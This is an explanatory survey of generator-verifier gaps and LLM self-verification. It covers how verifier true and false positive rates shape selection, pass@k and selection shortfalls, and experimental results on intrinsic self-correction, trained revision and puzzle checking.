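# Generator-verifier gaps and the limits of language model self-verification

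## What it means for checking to be easier than producing

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next in a passage. It answers a question one token (a short piece of text) at a time, and because it usually picks each token partly at random, a second attempt at the same question may come out differently. The same model can also take a question with a finished answer and judge the answer right or wrong, or score it out of ten. A model that produces answers is called a generator, and whatever judges them is called a verifier. When one model does both jobs under different prompts, this is called self-verification.

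Developers use verdicts to revise, to select and to train. In revision, the model reads comments on its answer and writes a new one. This is called intrinsic self-correction when the model writes the comments itself, using only the problem and its first answer. In selection, the model writes many answers and the system returns one that the verifier rates highly. A common version is rejection sampling, where the model generates answers until the verifier accepts one. In training, developers keep the accepted answers and adjust the model to make similar ones more likely, so the verifier's mistakes also affect the model's later answers.

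A verdict is useful only if it carries some information that the answer lacked. Outside checkers can provide that information. Running a program shows whether it crashes, a proof checker tests every line of a formal proof against the rules of logic, and an answer key or human expert may supply knowledge the model lacks. In a closed loop, every verdict comes from the model and no new evidence enters. People hope a closed loop can still work because they believe checking is easier than producing. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) calls this the recurring finding of a large literature, and many systems that generate and then verify depend on it.

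### Computational, factual and aesthetic gaps

Researchers have used the term "generator-verifier gap" for several different things. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) sort them into computational, factual and aesthetic gaps.

The computational gap is the difference in computation between finding a solution and checking one. Graph colouring is a standard example. Given points with lines between some of them, the task is to colour the points so that no line joins two of the same colour. With 20 points and three colours, there are about 3.5 billion ways to colour the points. Checking a proposed colouring only requires looking at each line once, and there are at most 54 lines if the graph can be drawn on a page without any of them crossing.

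Computer scientists call a procedure fast if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve fast, and NP is the class for which it can check a proposed solution fast. The P versus NP question is whether the two classes are the same. Davidson and colleagues write that finding is provably harder than checking for many problems, but this overstates the case for NP problems such as colouring, because the question is still open. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart that theorists had long considered a warm-up for P ≠ NP (Aaronson 2026, *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*), but these proofs do not settle P versus NP.

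Anyone with a verifier also has a slow generator, because they can propose candidates one after another and test each. The computational gap is therefore the computation that this search requires, as *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) describes it, and P versus NP is the question of whether a cleverer method can always avoid that computation.

The gap on factual questions is the difference between recall and recognition, and has little to do with search. People who can't remember a name can often pick it out of a list. Similarly, a model may fail on "What is the capital of France?" and still answer "Is Paris the capital of France?" correctly. Davidson and colleagues suggest that the form of the task contributes, because a model gives a verdict by choosing between two words, but writes an answer by choosing each token from its whole vocabulary, and can go wrong at each step.

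That difference in form also makes the two abilities hard to compare. Flipping a coin scores 50% on yes-or-no questions if half the proposed answers are false, and always saying "yes" scores 90% if only a tenth are false. Davidson and colleagues therefore subtract the score of always giving the more common verdict before they credit a model with any skill at checking. The choice of false answers also matters, because a model will reject "Banana" as the capital of France far more readily than "London". When a model checks its own work, the false answers are ones plausible enough for it to have generated.

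The aesthetic gap is the difference in difficulty between judging a work and making one. Many readers can recognise that Shakespeare is good but could not write anything comparable. *Rubric Curriculum RL* argues that the gap is wider for creative work, because the maker has to find something both good and new. But no exact test exists to confirm the judgement. A story that a judge prefers is only more likely to be good, unlike a graph colouring that passes its check, which is correct. Choosing work by such judgements therefore raises its expected quality but does not guarantee that the chosen work is good.

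Some checking also requires producing, because the verifier must first write down what would count as a correct answer before it can apply that standard. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* distinguishes judging a given answer from listing every acceptable answer in advance. It also cites earlier work in which, contrary to the usual pattern, language models were better at writing test oracles (the lines in a software test that state the expected outcome) than at classifying which oracles were correct.

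### Why complexity theory does not settle the matter for a language model

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) argue in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* that even though graph colourings are easier to check than to find, it doesn't follow that a language model must be better at checking them. Complexity theory describes how many steps an algorithm needs. To the extent that a language model is doing something like approximate retrieval, assembling an answer from patterns in its training text, the number of steps in the best algorithm has no particular bearing on how often the model is right.

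Complexity classes also describe the hardest members of families of problems that grow without limit, so they don't establish how hard any one puzzle of fixed size is. An easy method of checking helps only a verifier that carries it out. A program can compare the two ends of every line with one short loop. A language model has to write out the comparisons or guess the result without doing so, and it can skip a line or misread a colour.

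Another argument that checking is easier starts from how models work rather than from complexity classes. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) treats a piece of reasoning as a path from premises to conclusion. A model generating that path has to find a whole sequence of deductions that fit together, and it is hard to keep a long sequence coherent when producing text one token at a time. A model verifying the path only has to test whether each step follows. The paper presents this as an intuition, and it assumes that the model can judge single steps well, which depends on training as much as on logic. In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025) guess that the models they tested had seen plenty of checked mathematics in training but hardly any checked sudoku. They suggest this is why most of the models gained nothing from checking sudoku puzzles, even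 though sudoku should in theory benefit more from checking.

So the size of the gap has to come from measurement, for a particular model on a particular kind of task.

### Measuring the gap

Song and colleagues supply the definition. Let f be a generator and J(f) the average score of its answers, taken over the questions in a test and over the different answers f might give to each. If every answer is simply right or wrong, J(f) is the accuracy. Now let a verifier g score each answer, and turn each score into a weight. The reweighted generator gives an answer with a probability proportional to f's original probability times that weight. Then

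gap(f, g) = J(f reweighted by g's scores) − J(f).

The simplest case is filtering, which gives weight one to answers that score above some threshold and weight zero to the others. A more gradual scheme increases the weight exponentially with the score, which corresponds to a common form of reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding some of its outputs). When f and g are the same model, the formula measures what self-verification adds.

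Their worked example is a school problem. Weng earns $12 an hour for babysitting and worked for 50 minutes yesterday, so she earned $10. The generator writes five solutions. Three arrive at $10, one rounds 50 minutes to half an hour and gets $6, and one makes the same error, adds a $2 bonus that isn't in the problem, and gets $8. The generator's accuracy is therefore 60%. The verifier accepts two of the correct solutions and wrongly rejects the third. It rejects the $6 solution but accepts the $8 one. Two of the three accepted solutions are correct, so accuracy among them is 66.7% and the gap is 6.7 percentage points.

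Filtering helped even though only three of this verifier's five verdicts were correct, which is 60%, the same as the generator's accuracy. A verifier that accepted all five solutions would also have been right 60% of the time, but it would have added nothing. Comparing accuracy at checking with accuracy at producing is therefore a poor way to predict whether a loop will work. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) warn against judging verifiers by accuracy for this reason in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*. A verifier is useful when it is more likely to accept correct answers than incorrect ones.

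A second requirement is that the answers differ. If a generator always wrote the same solution to the babysitting problem, reweighting could not change the result. The generator's accuracy also limits the gap. A generator that is right 99% of the time can gain at most one point, and its few errors are probably subtle. Song and colleagues therefore also report a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the room left for improvement. In the babysitting example, the room for improvement was 40 points and the relative gap is about 17%.

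### What an acceptance is worth

A verifier's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of a generator's correct answers that it accepts, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of incorrect answers it accepts. Measuring these rates requires oracle labels, which are true verdicts from an answer key. In the babysitting example, the TPR was two thirds and the FPR was one half.

Suppose a generator is right 60% of the time and a verifier has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3. Out of 1,000 answers, 600 are correct and 540 of those pass. Of the 400 incorrect answers, 120 pass. The accepted pile holds 660 answers, 540 of them correct, so an accepted answer is right 82% of the time. Writing p for the generator's accuracy, the same sum in general is

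accuracy of accepted answers = p·TPR / (p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR).

This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, and it is simpler in terms of odds. The odds of being right are the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong. Before checking, they are p / (1 − p). Among accepted answers, they are p·TPR / ((1 − p)·FPR), which is the old odds times TPR/FPR. In the example, the odds start at 1.5 (60 to 40), the ratio TPR/FPR is 3, and the odds after acceptance are 4.5, which is 82% again. If the ratio is 1, the verifier accepts right and wrong answers equally often, so its approval leaves the odds unchanged. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) builds a theory of reliable systems on this way of updating odds.

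If the verifier's FPR is 0.6 instead of 0.3, it still accepts 540 correct answers but now accepts 240 incorrect ones, and accuracy among accepted answers drops to 69%. This removes more than half of the benefit of checking, even though the verifier accepts correct answers at the same rate as before.

The table shows the same generator with different values of the two rates. The last column gives the average number of answers the system must draw before the verifier accepts one.

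| TPR | FPR | TPR/FPR | Accuracy of accepted answers | Average draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 3 | 82% | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 69% | 1.3 |
| 0.45 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 69% | 2.6 |
| 1.0 | 0.3 | 3.3 | 83% | 1.4 |
| 0.3 | 0 | no limit | 100% | 5.6 |

Rejecting correct answers does harm, since halving the TPR lowers the ratio as much as doubling the FPR. But eliminating wrongful acceptances helps much more than eliminating wrongful rejections. A verifier that accepts every correct answer and 30% of incorrect ones reaches at most 83%. One that rejects 70% of correct answers but accepts no incorrect ones reaches 100%, though it needs about four more draws. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) describes the same asymmetry, in which the system can draw again after a wrongful rejection, but a wrongful acceptance ends the search with a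 wrong answer.

More sampling doesn't fix a high FPR either. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) derives the success rate for a fixed number of draws, where the system submits one of the accepted answers at random and fails if there are none. With the rates in the table's top row, the formula gives 54% for one draw, 72% for two and 79% for three, then levels off at 82%. A single draw does worse than no checking because the verifier sometimes rejects a correct answer, leaving nothing to submit. A stronger model that is right 85% of the time on its first try beats this generator and verifier no matter how many answers they sample.

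If a second verifier has the same rates and makes its mistakes independently of the first, its approval multiplies the odds by 3 again, from 4.5 to 13.5, and accuracy reaches 93%. This gain depends on independence, since a second verdict that merely repeats the first multiplies the odds by 1. Self-verification has a related problem, because the misunderstanding that led a model to write a wrong answer may also lead it to approve that answer. The FPR that matters for a closed loop is therefore the one on the model's own mistakes, and a low FPR on mistakes from another source is little evidence that this one is low.

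Averages over a whole test can also make a verifier look better than it is. Suppose half the questions are easy, with 90% of answers correct, and half are hard, with 30% correct. A verifier that cannot tell right answers from wrong ones on any question, but accepts nine in ten answers to easy questions and one in ten to hard ones, raises accuracy from 60% overall to 84% among accepted answers. Accuracy rises only because a larger share of the accepted answers are to easy questions, not because the answers to any question have improved. Song and colleagues' definition reweights answers within each question, so it gives this verifier a gap of zero.

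### Correct answers that go unchosen

Another quantity, often given the same name, starts from pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. This is the best result that selecting among the attempts could achieve, and some papers call it coverage. If a model solved every problem with the same probability p, pass@k would be 1 − (1 − p)^k, but real problems differ in difficulty, so this formula can be far off. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, solves problems from the MATH benchmark of competition mathematics 27% of the time on average. If the problems were all equally hard, its pass@10 would be 96%. Iyengar calculates 61% from the measured success rates. The figure is lower because the model almost always fails on 44 of the 128 problems in the sample.

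Researchers usually estimate pass@k by drawing a larger number of answers, n, counting the c correct ones, and calculating the chance that k answers picked from that pool include at least one correct answer. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) shows that this estimate is unbiased, while the simpler formula 1 − (1 − c/n)^k gives figures that are consistently too low. With two correct answers out of ten, for example, the unbiased estimate of pass@5 is 78%, while the simpler formula gives 67%.

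Pass@k assumes that the correct attempt can be identified. A verifier with oracle labels can always identify it, so its success rate equals pass@k. Real systems need another way to choose, and the simplest is self-consistency, which samples several answers to the same question and keeps the most common one. This doesn't require judging each answer separately, and it works when correct attempts agree and wrong ones vary. It fails when the most common answer is wrong, so it cannot select a correct answer that appears only rarely, as *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) points out.

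The selection shortfall is pass@k minus the share of problems on which the chosen answer is correct. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025) call this difference the generation-verification gap in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, and they aim to shrink it. Song and colleagues define their gap as a gain over the generator's unaided accuracy, so a larger value is better. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) defines the gap as Song and colleagues do, but with the majority vote in place of the verifier. Lu and colleagues use a similar measure, "verifier gain", which is the accuracy of accepted answers minus the accuracy of the solver.

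The generator-verifier gap and the selection shortfall can both be large at once. On the same MATH problems, Iyengar reports that a majority vote over Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers stays near 43% correct while coverage reaches 98%. If the vote counts as a verifier, the gap is 16 points, from 27% to 43%, and the shortfall is 55 points, from 43% to 98%. A reader would conclude from the gap alone that selection works, or from the shortfall alone that it hardly works at all.

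Drawing more answers raises coverage but doesn't make the correct ones easier to identify. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) proves this with a simple example in which a generator proposes M possible actions equally often, and exactly one of them is bad. With M = 10, nine in ten proposals are sound. But the distribution of samples is the same whichever action is bad, so a selector that sees only the samples can't tell which action to avoid, even with a million of them.

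## Asking a model to review its own reasoning

In the simplest closed loop, a model is prompted to find problems in its own answer and then write a better one. A retest in autumn 2023 found that this tended to make reasoning worse, although that spring it had seemed an easy way to improve almost anything a model wrote.

### The hopes of 2023

In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) had one model write an answer, write feedback on it, and rewrite the answer using the feedback. The prompts include examples of feedback that points to a particular phrase or line and proposes a change. The model repeats the last two steps for up to four rounds, and sees every earlier draft and comment each time it rewrites. Across seven tasks with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4, scores rose by about 20 points on average.

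Most of the seven tasks Madaan and colleagues tested were matters of style or preference, such as turning a favourable review into a hostile one or making a program easier to read. On school mathematics problems, where each answer is right or wrong, the three models gained between zero and 0.2 points. About a quarter of ChatGPT's solutions were wrong, but its feedback was "everything looks good" for 94% of them all. It therefore accepted at least three quarters of its own mistakes, even if it criticised only wrong solutions. When Madaan and colleagues used the answer key to send back only the wrong solutions, GPT-3.5 gained 4.8 points instead of none, and ChatGPT gained 1.4.

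*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) added a memory of failed attempts. After each failure, the model writes a short note on what went wrong, and the note goes into the prompt for the next attempt. To decide whether a programming attempt had failed, the system ran tests that the model had written itself. For HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, it compared each answer with the answer key. Accuracy on 100 of these questions rose by 20 points. The paper describes the model as correcting its mistakes "without access to the ground truth answer", which is true in the sense that the model never saw the right answer, but it was told when its own answer was wrong. Because the system retried only the answers that the key showed to be wrong, the retries could not lower accuracy.

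### The same loop without an answer key

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when a model has to decide for itself whether to keep its answer. They first asked the model the question, then told it, "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer," and finally asked it to improve its answer based on those problems. Repeating the last two prompts gives a second round. They took most of the prompts' wording from Reflexion and from RCI, another 2023 method whose gains had depended on the answer key.

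Huang and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on 1,319 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark, 1,221 multiple-choice questions from CommonSenseQA, and 100 HotpotQA questions without access to Wikipedia. To save money, they tested GPT-4 on random samples of 200 questions from each of the first two sets, and on 100 from HotpotQA. They also ran the review loop with oracle labels, using the correct answers to stop it as soon as the model was right.

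| Model and questions | First answer | After one review | After two reviews | With oracle labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 29.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 85.5% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 49.0% | 43.0% | 59.0% |

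GPT-4 got eight fewer of the 200 GSM8K questions right after one review and 13 fewer after two, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain. The direction is more certain, because no model did better after review on any of the sets. Llama-2-70B, an open model from Meta, fell from 62.0% to 36.5% on GSM8K. GPT-4-Turbo fell from 91.5% to 88.0% and then recovered to 90.0%. Because the instruction to "find problems" may presuppose that there are some, Huang and colleagues tried three other review prompts on these two models, including one that tells the model to assume the answer could be either correct or incorrect. None of them raised accuracy, and even with the best one, GPT-4-Turbo got one fewer GSM8K question right than it had before review.

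GPT-3.5's score on CommonSenseQA halved because the wrong options often look relevant to the question, and a request to find problems nudges the model towards switching to one of them. Switching answers can also account for most of the gain with oracle labels. Each question has five options, so random guessing among the options not yet tried would fix half of the wrong answers within two rounds. That would take GPT-3.5 from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% it reached.

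Two of the mathematics problems show self-review working and failing. In one, a woman invites 16 friends, needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest because a quarter won't come, and pays $2 a bag. GPT-3.5 first subtracted the absent quarter twice and answered $18, then corrected this to $24 on review. In the other, a man eats two yogurts a day for 30 days, at four for $5. GPT-3.5 correctly answered $75, but on review it reported a mistake that wasn't there. Across GSM8K, it kept its first answer about three quarters of the time, and it changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse.

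Huang and colleagues conclude that the models could not properly judge their own reasoning. They add that a review prompt provides no new evidence about the question, so the extra text may only pull the model away from the answer it would otherwise have given. They limit this claim to reasoning and accept that models can judge a reply's tone or safety well enough to improve it.

### Extra calls and better instructions

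A loop that calls the model many times should also beat other methods that use the same number of calls. Huang and colleagues applied this test to multi-agent debate, in which several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and then revise their own. With three copies of GPT-3.5 and two rounds of debate, the method uses nine responses per question. It scored 83.0% on GSM8K, compared with 76.7% for a single response. Self-consistency, which takes the most common answer, scored 88.2% with nine responses and 82.5% with three. The copies' criticism of one another therefore added no visible benefit beyond that of having several answers, and debate made worse use of those answers than a plain vote.

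Feedback can also improve an answer by stating a requirement that the first prompt left unclear, which explains one of Self-Refine's largest gains. In the CommonGen-Hard task, the model has to write a coherent text containing 20 to 30 given concepts. ChatGPT covered 44% of the concepts at first and 67% after revision. The original prompt did not make clear that the text had to include every concept, but the feedback step listed the missing ones. When Huang and colleagues put the requirement in the first prompt, with "ALL" in capitals, coverage on the first attempt rose to 81.8%. Revising these drafts with Self-Refine lowered it to 75.1%.

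### When a round of revision helps

A little algebra explains why the same review can help one model and hurt another. Let p be the accuracy before review, a the chance that review spoils a right answer, and b the chance that it fixes a wrong one. Afterwards, the right answers are those that were right and survived, plus those that were wrong and got better:

new accuracy = p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b.

This is higher than p only if

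b(1 − p) > a·p.

Self-review raises accuracy only if the model's chance of fixing a given wrong answer, divided by its chance of spoiling a given right one, exceeds p/(1 − p), the odds that its first answer is right, where p is its initial accuracy. GPT-4 initially answered 191 of 200 GSM8K questions correctly (95.5%), so it had to be more than about 21 times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. If it had fixed all nine wrong answers but spoiled 5% of the right ones, its score would still have fallen slightly. Its score fell by eight questions in the first round of review, so it spoiled at least eight of the 191 right answers, or about 4%.

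If a and b stay the same from round to round, accuracy settles where the fixes and the spoiled answers balance, which is at

b/(a + b).

Suppose each round of review makes a fraction a of the right answers wrong and corrects a fraction b of the wrong ones. Over repeated rounds, accuracy approaches b/(a + b), and each round multiplies the distance from that limit by 1 − a − b. If a is 5% and b is 30%, the limit is about 86%, regardless of the starting accuracy. A model that starts at 60% rises to 69% and then 75%, while one that starts at 95% falls to 92% and then 90%.

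With oracle labels, a is zero, so the limit is 100% for any b above zero, and even blind guessing eventually reaches it. A rise in accuracy under oracle labels is therefore very weak evidence that a model can review its own work.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derive the same formula and compare it with five rounds of revision by eight models on eight datasets. They estimated the two rates from a single round, and the predicted curves fit the later rounds closely. When they changed the starting accuracy, the models still ended at the same level. Most of their models are small or old, and their review prompt repeats the question. The formula also can't be exactly right for a whole test, because the mistakes left after one review are probably harder to fix than the ones it corrected.

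### Finding an error and fixing it

When a model revises its own answer, it first rejects the answer and then writes a new one, whether the revision corrects a mistake or introduces one. The weak point could therefore be either its judgment of the first answer or its rewriting.

In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested finding errors separately from correcting them. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions from Google's PaLM 2 to five kinds of puzzle, including sorting words alphabetically and tracking objects as people swap them. For four of the five kinds, non-experts marked the first wrong step and agreed almost perfectly. The researchers then asked five language models to find the same step. GPT-4 did best, but it correctly located the error, or correctly reported that there was none, in only 53% of the solutions. PaLM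 2 was right about at most 25% of its own solutions.

In the second half of the experiment, Tyen and colleagues told PaLM 2 where the first error was. The model discarded that step, generated a different one and continued. Depending on the puzzle, this fixed between 18% and 44% of the wrong answers. It also changed between 0% and 11% of the right answers to wrong ones, because a solution can contain a wrong step and still reach the right answer. When the location was chosen at random, the procedure fixed fewer wrong answers on every puzzle, between 5% and 22%.

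So the model could often repair a mistake that it could not find, but revision was still far from safe. On the object-tracking puzzles, it spoiled 6.7% of right answers and fixed 43.9% of wrong ones. Tyen and colleagues calculate that revision at these rates would raise an accuracy of 50% to 68.6% but lower one of 99% to 92.8%. The estimates of how often revision spoils a right answer are rough, since most types of puzzle had only 45 right answers to test. The hint also gave the model both the location of an error and the fact that there was one.

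*LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models struggle to locate the first error in a student's solution even with a correct solution beside it, so not knowing the answer is not the only difficulty. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) tested a Claude model on 148 mathematics problems that it had got wrong. The model recognised only 15 of its solutions as incorrect when asked to judge them, but fixed 43 when asked to correct them without hints. When the prompt gave the location of the error, it fixed only 19. A DeepSeek model did better with the hint, fixing eight of 30 problems compared with five unaided, but the sample is too small to say much.

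The Claude result suggests that a model can sometimes fix a wrong answer without detecting the error. It solves the problem again and happens to do better. Solving it again could be as likely to spoil right answers as to fix wrong ones, and *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* tested only wrong answers, so it measures b but not a. The Claude model was right 70% of the time on the full set and fixed 29% of its errors, so by the condition above, review would help overall if it spoiled fewer than about 12% of right answers. The DeepSeek model was right 94% of the time and fixed 17% of its errors, so its threshold is about 1%.

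### Training a model to revise

If prompting leaves *a* too high, training may lower it. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) started with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. The model scored 52.6% on the MATH benchmark at its first attempt and 41.4% after reviewing its answers. The review corrected wrong answers on 4.6% of all problems and made correct answers wrong on 15.8%.

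Kumar and colleagues first tried to train the model on examples of good revisions. In one version, they trained it to imitate its own successful corrections. The model then changed even more right answers to wrong ones than before, perhaps because every example showed a first answer that needed changing. Adding examples in which a right answer stayed right fixed this problem, but the gain was only 0.4 points. Another version paired wrong answers with right ones and gained 1.8 points. They identify two causes. A model trained on a fixed collection of mistakes learns to fix those, and does worse on the new mistakes it makes after training. It can also score well in training by writing the best first answer it can and leaving it unchanged, so it doesn't learn to revise.

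Their method, SCoRe, uses reinforcement learning on answers the model generates during training. In the first stage, the model receives a reward for a correct second answer, while a penalty keeps its first answers close to those of the original model so that it can't succeed just by improving them. In the second stage, both answers receive rewards, and the second also receives a bonus proportional to its reward minus the first answer's reward. The bonus is positive for fixing a wrong answer, negative for making a correct one wrong, and zero if correctness doesn't change.

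After training, the model scored 60.0% on its first attempt and 64.4% after review. Review had lowered the score by 11.2 points before training and now raised it by 4.4, a swing of 15.6 points. Of that swing, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones and 1.2 from fixing more wrong answers. Removing the first stage cut the gain from review to 2.2 points, and removing the bonus cut it to 2.6. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, a version trained from Gemini 1.0 Pro went from 52.4% to 64.6% with one review.

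Kumar and colleagues also compared revision with extra samples, as Huang and colleagues had asked. A majority vote over 32 independent attempts per problem gained 7.4 points, while a vote after 16 attempts and a revision of each gained 10.5. But SCoRe needs an answer key throughout training, since every reward depends on whether an answer is right. The trained model revises without outside feedback, but its judgement comes partly from that answer key. Kumar and colleagues trained for only one round of revision, so later rounds may help less.

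### Newer models and easier checks

The most detailed recent test uses prompts alone. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, gave five models a first attempt and one review on several kinds of task. Three of the tests have right and wrong answers:

- SAT, with 234 logic puzzles. Each lists conditions such as "x1 is true or x15 is false" and asks for values that satisfy all of them.
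- BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, with 400 multiple-choice questions and about 500 that need a short written answer.
- Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), with 200 multiple-choice questions at expert level.

On SAT, the model checks and revises its answer in one step, while on the other two it writes a critique and then a new answer. The models were Mistral Large, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V3.1, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Google withdrew Gemini 3 Pro Preview partway through, so the experiment used Gemini 2.5 Pro for HLE instead.

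Stav and colleagues report fixed and spoiled answers as shares of all questions. Dividing the fixed share by the share of answers that were initially wrong gives b, and dividing the spoiled share by the share that were initially right gives a. The table shows both rates for some of their results and for Gemini 1.5 Flash before and after SCoRe.

| Model and test | First answer | After review | Wrong answers fixed (b) | Right answers spoiled (a) |
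|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, MATH (Kumar and colleagues) | 52.6% | 41.4% | 10% | 30% |
| The same after SCoRe (Kumar and colleagues) | 60.0% | 64.4% | 15% | 2% |
| Mistral Large, SAT (Stav and colleagues) | 34.6% | 65.0% | 50% | 6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT (Stav and colleagues) | 75.6% | 93.6% | 74% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH multiple choice (Stav and colleagues) | 35.0% | 34.5% | 20% | 38% |
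| Claude Haiku 4.5, HLE (Stav and colleagues) | 11.0% | 13.5% | 12% | 77% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, BBEH written answers (Stav and colleagues) | 80.9% | 82.3% | 9% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, HLE (Stav and colleagues) | 34.2% | 35.4% | 16% | 27% |

SAT is the clear success, with all five models improving and together removing about two thirds of their errors. A model can check a proposed solution by going through the conditions one at a time, which is the procedure given in the review prompt. Right answers pass this check, so a is close to zero.

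On HLE, Claude Haiku 4.5's score improved after review even though it could hardly tell which of its answers to keep. It started with 22 right answers out of 200. During review it changed 17 of them to wrong answers and corrected 22 of the 178 wrong ones, for a net gain of five. If those rates held, its accuracy would level off at about 14% however many times it reviewed its work. Mistral Large, DeepSeek V3.1 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite also lost more than half of their right answers and still gained overall, because they had so few right answers to begin with.

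To see which tasks benefit from review, Stav and colleagues had two other language models rate the 23 kinds of task in BBEH for how easy an answer is to check and how much reasoning it takes. Tasks rated higher on either measure tended to gain more, with correlations of 0.65 for ease of checking and 0.54 for reasoning. Review raised scores by 16 points on zebra puzzles, in which a list of clues determines who lives where, and lowered them by four points on film recommendations. There are exceptions, such as a task about geometric shapes that demands a lot of reasoning but got slightly worse results after review. The ratings are also only the judgments of two models.

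Some of the improvement on BBEH may not come from review. The first prompt describes the model as a "precise short-answer engine", or the multiple-choice equivalent, and specifies a fixed answer format. The final prompt allows it to think step by step. A model that follows both instructions literally reasons only the second time it answers, which is much the same problem as the weak first prompt on CommonGen-Hard. On HLE, where the first prompt already calls for step-by-step reasoning, only two of the five models improved by a statistically significant amount. The study also doesn't compare review with a majority vote over the same number of calls, so it doesn't show whether review was the best use of them.

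### Does the 2023 finding still hold?

Review does not generally lower accuracy. When Stav and colleagues tested five models on four sets of right-or-wrong questions, accuracy rose in 18 of 20 cases, and 14 of those rises were statistically significant. The explanation Huang and colleagues gave has held up better. Where answers are hard to check, models still change a large share of their right answers to wrong ones, and whether overall accuracy rises or falls depends mostly on how many answers they had right to begin with.

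Reasoning models, which developers train to write out long working before they answer, gain less from being asked to review their reasoning. They already do much of their checking before the first answer and start with fewer mistakes to fix. The Gemini Pro models improved by one to three points on the four sets. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) likewise finds that added self-correction methods bring reasoning models only marginal gains for extra computation, although its main example is DeepSeek-V3, usually classed as an ordinary chat model. Reasoning models can still recover from mistakes. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) planted errors in the working of several models, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 recovered best.

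Self-review seems to start failing once the model has committed to an answer. *RefineBench* (2025) followed DeepSeek-R1 through several rounds of revising its own work. In the first round, the model often stopped to check itself and consider alternatives. It did this much less from the second round on, and by the third it mostly confirmed that its previous answer was coherent and rarely looked for a different approach. It had particular difficulty improving when its first answer was wrong. More thinking during revision does not necessarily help, at least for small models. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) finds that their self-correction accuracy falls as their reasoning gets longer, whether or not they were trained as reasoning models. Its experiments give the models oracle access, because a model that fails to improve with it will also fail without it.

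## Puzzles that are easy to check and facts that are hard to recall

Experiments show that the ease of a check doesn't determine how well a language model carries it out. GPT-4 failed at checking puzzle solutions, even though a few lines of code can settle whether a solution is right. Some models also recognised facts that they couldn't recall. This is surprising because no procedure derives a fact such as the score of an old basketball game, so a model that can't recall the score would seem to have no way of judging a proposed one.

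### GPT-4 as a checker of puzzles

Stechly and colleagues gave GPT-4 100 examples of each of four puzzles:

- Game of 24, where the player combines four given numbers by arithmetic to make 24.
- Graph colouring, with small graphs and the minimum number of colours stated in the prompt.
- Blocksworld, where the player moves blocks one at a time to build given stacks. It is a standard task in STRIPS planning, in which every action has fixed preconditions and effects.
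- Mystery Blocksworld, the same task with misleading words. Putting down a block becomes "succumb", for example, and a block in the hand has the property "pain".

GPT-4 proposed a solution and then judged it in a separate prompt. If it accepted the solution, the loop stopped. Otherwise, its critique went into the next prompt along with all the earlier attempts, for up to 15 rounds. In a second version, a program did the checking. The program was sound, meaning it never accepted a wrong solution, and it also accepted every right one. A third version dropped the feedback and repeated the original question until the program accepted an answer.

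| Puzzle | One attempt | Self-critique | Program, pass or fail only | Program, first error named | 15 fresh attempts | 25 fresh attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 38% | 28% | 42% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 37% | 40% | 44% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 87% | 68% | 72% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 8% | 9% | 14% |

With 100 puzzles of each kind, the drops from 5% to 3% and from 4% to 0% could be chance. The drop on graph colouring, a textbook example of a puzzle that is easy to check, is too large for that. Blocksworld was the exception, where self-critique raised the score by 15 points.

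### What one check requires

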